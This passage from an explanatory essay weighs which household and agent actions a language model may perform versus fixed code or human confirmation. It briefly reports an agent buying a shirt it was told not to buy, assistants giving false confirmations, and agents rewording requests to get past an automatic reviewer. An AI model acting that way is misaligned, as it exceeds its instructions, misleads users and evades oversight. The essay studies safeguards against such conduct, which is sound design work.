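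Controls outside the model restrict it more firmly than training does. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, administrators decide which apps and actions the company's workplace agents can use.

Auto-review replaces a person's approval with an automatic judgement. OpenAI compared its acceptance rate with a sample of actions that users had approved. It also stops Codex after repeated denials, so that the agent is less likely to find a wording that gets past the reviewer. This seems a sensible way to spare people from approving hundreds of routine steps when the actions are program edits, which a developer can usually reverse. A lock needs only a PIN check, which is simpler and easier to verify than a reviewer's judgement.

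Google's policies for homes, with mandatory PINs for locks and no security actions in the Gemini phone app, come closer to a fixed prohibition.

### Five criteria and seven cases

The comparison of losses suggests asking how severe the harm would be from taking an action wrongly and from not taking it, whether anyone could reverse it, and how long it would take someone to notice a mistake. An action that is reversible in theory may not be in practice if the mistake stays hidden.

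Two further criteria are less obvious from the formula. One is how easily a programmer can state a rule for the action, because the fixed path has to take little effort to build. The other is who bears the harm. Adding up losses treats everyone's as interchangeable, but a person who can accept a risk to their own sleep can't accept a risk of burglary on behalf of a housemate.

These criteria give different answers for the following seven actions:

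| Action | What the model may do | What stays with fixed code or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a morning alarm | Interpret, choose among existing alarms, execute | Announcing which alarm is off |
| Unlock a door | Interpret, choose the door | Checking the PIN, unlocking |
| Start an oven | Interpret, propose a temperature and time | Confirmation at the oven, starting, automatic shut-off |
| Call emergency services | Interpret, choose, execute after a countdown | A button and set phrases that bypass the model |
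| Set a medicine reminder | Interpret, propose a schedule | Confirmation, storing the schedule, giving the reminder |
| Make a payment | Interpret, propose a payee and amount | Approval, payment |
| Stop a robot | Interpret, choose "stop", execute | A stop button that the model can't block, any restart |

Cancelling the wrong alarm usually does moderate harm, and only to the person who gave the command, but they may not notice the mistake until they have overslept. A PIN would be excessive, and it is enough for fixed code to announce, "The 6:30 alarm is off. The 7:00 alarm is still on." But the model shouldn't be free to choose among every device with "alarm" in its name, because one might be a burglar alarm.

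Unlocking a door should require a PIN rather than depend on the model's judgement. A mistake can be severe and can go unnoticed all night, and it affects everyone in the home. The rule is easy to state, and entering the PIN takes a few seconds. Refusing to unlock the door can also do harm, for instance if a child is outside in the cold, so a household needs a key or keypad that works when the assistant doesn't.

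**Starting an oven** should require confirmation at the oven itself. People want a model's help with this, since it can work out a suitable temperature for a frozen pizza. But if the oven starts with nobody home, a tea towel left on top could catch fire before anyone notices. Confirming at the oven shows that someone is there, whereas a spoken "yes" could come from another floor. Turning the oven off is much safer, so the model can do that on its own unless it would ruin a large dinner.

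The model should call emergency services on weaker evidence than it needs for any other action, but false calls delay help for other people. Suppose a household gives 20 commands a day and the model mistakes one in 10,000 for a plea for help. One home would then make 0.73 false calls a year, and a million homes would make 730,000. If a loud ten-second countdown let people cancel 95% of them, 36,500 would remain. Calling a relative or neighbour first when the plea is unclear would reduce that further. If nobody responds during the countdown, the call has to go through, because a person who has collapsed can't confirm it.

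A missed or double dose of medicine can be serious, and the person who relies on a reminder may be the least able to notice that it is wrong. The model can interpret "after dinner" and propose 7:30 p.m., but fixed code should read the schedule back before storing it and give the reminder at that time without consulting the model again. The false confirmations that users of Alexa+ and Wear OS have reported would be especially harmful here. If someone asks whether they have already taken a tablet, the system should answer from a record that they or a carer made, and say "I don't know" rather than guess.

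Many payments are partly reversible through refunds, but the buyer may not see the charge for weeks. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which someone tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the instruction. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill from July 2026, begins to address agents that act for a user.

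Fixed code could close much of this gap by showing the buyer the payee and the exact amount, storing the approval, and refusing any charge that doesn't match it. For small purchases, a household might prefer a weekly spending limit. The model could then buy milk without asking, but could waste no more than that limit.

A robot's stop command should not depend on a language model alone, because the model may respond too slowly. If a model takes two seconds to respond, an arm moving at half a metre a second travels a metre in that time. A simple detector for the word "stop" should therefore act first, with the model recognising requests that a fixed list might miss, such as "whoa, not there!" The physical stop button should work regardless of what the detector or the model is doing. Under the Machinery Regulation, the emergency stop has to work in every operating mode, and releasing it may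 permit a restart but must not cause one.

An unnecessary stop usually wastes only a few seconds. It can still be dangerous if the robot is carrying something heavy, so the regulation also prohibits a machine from dropping or throwing what it holds.
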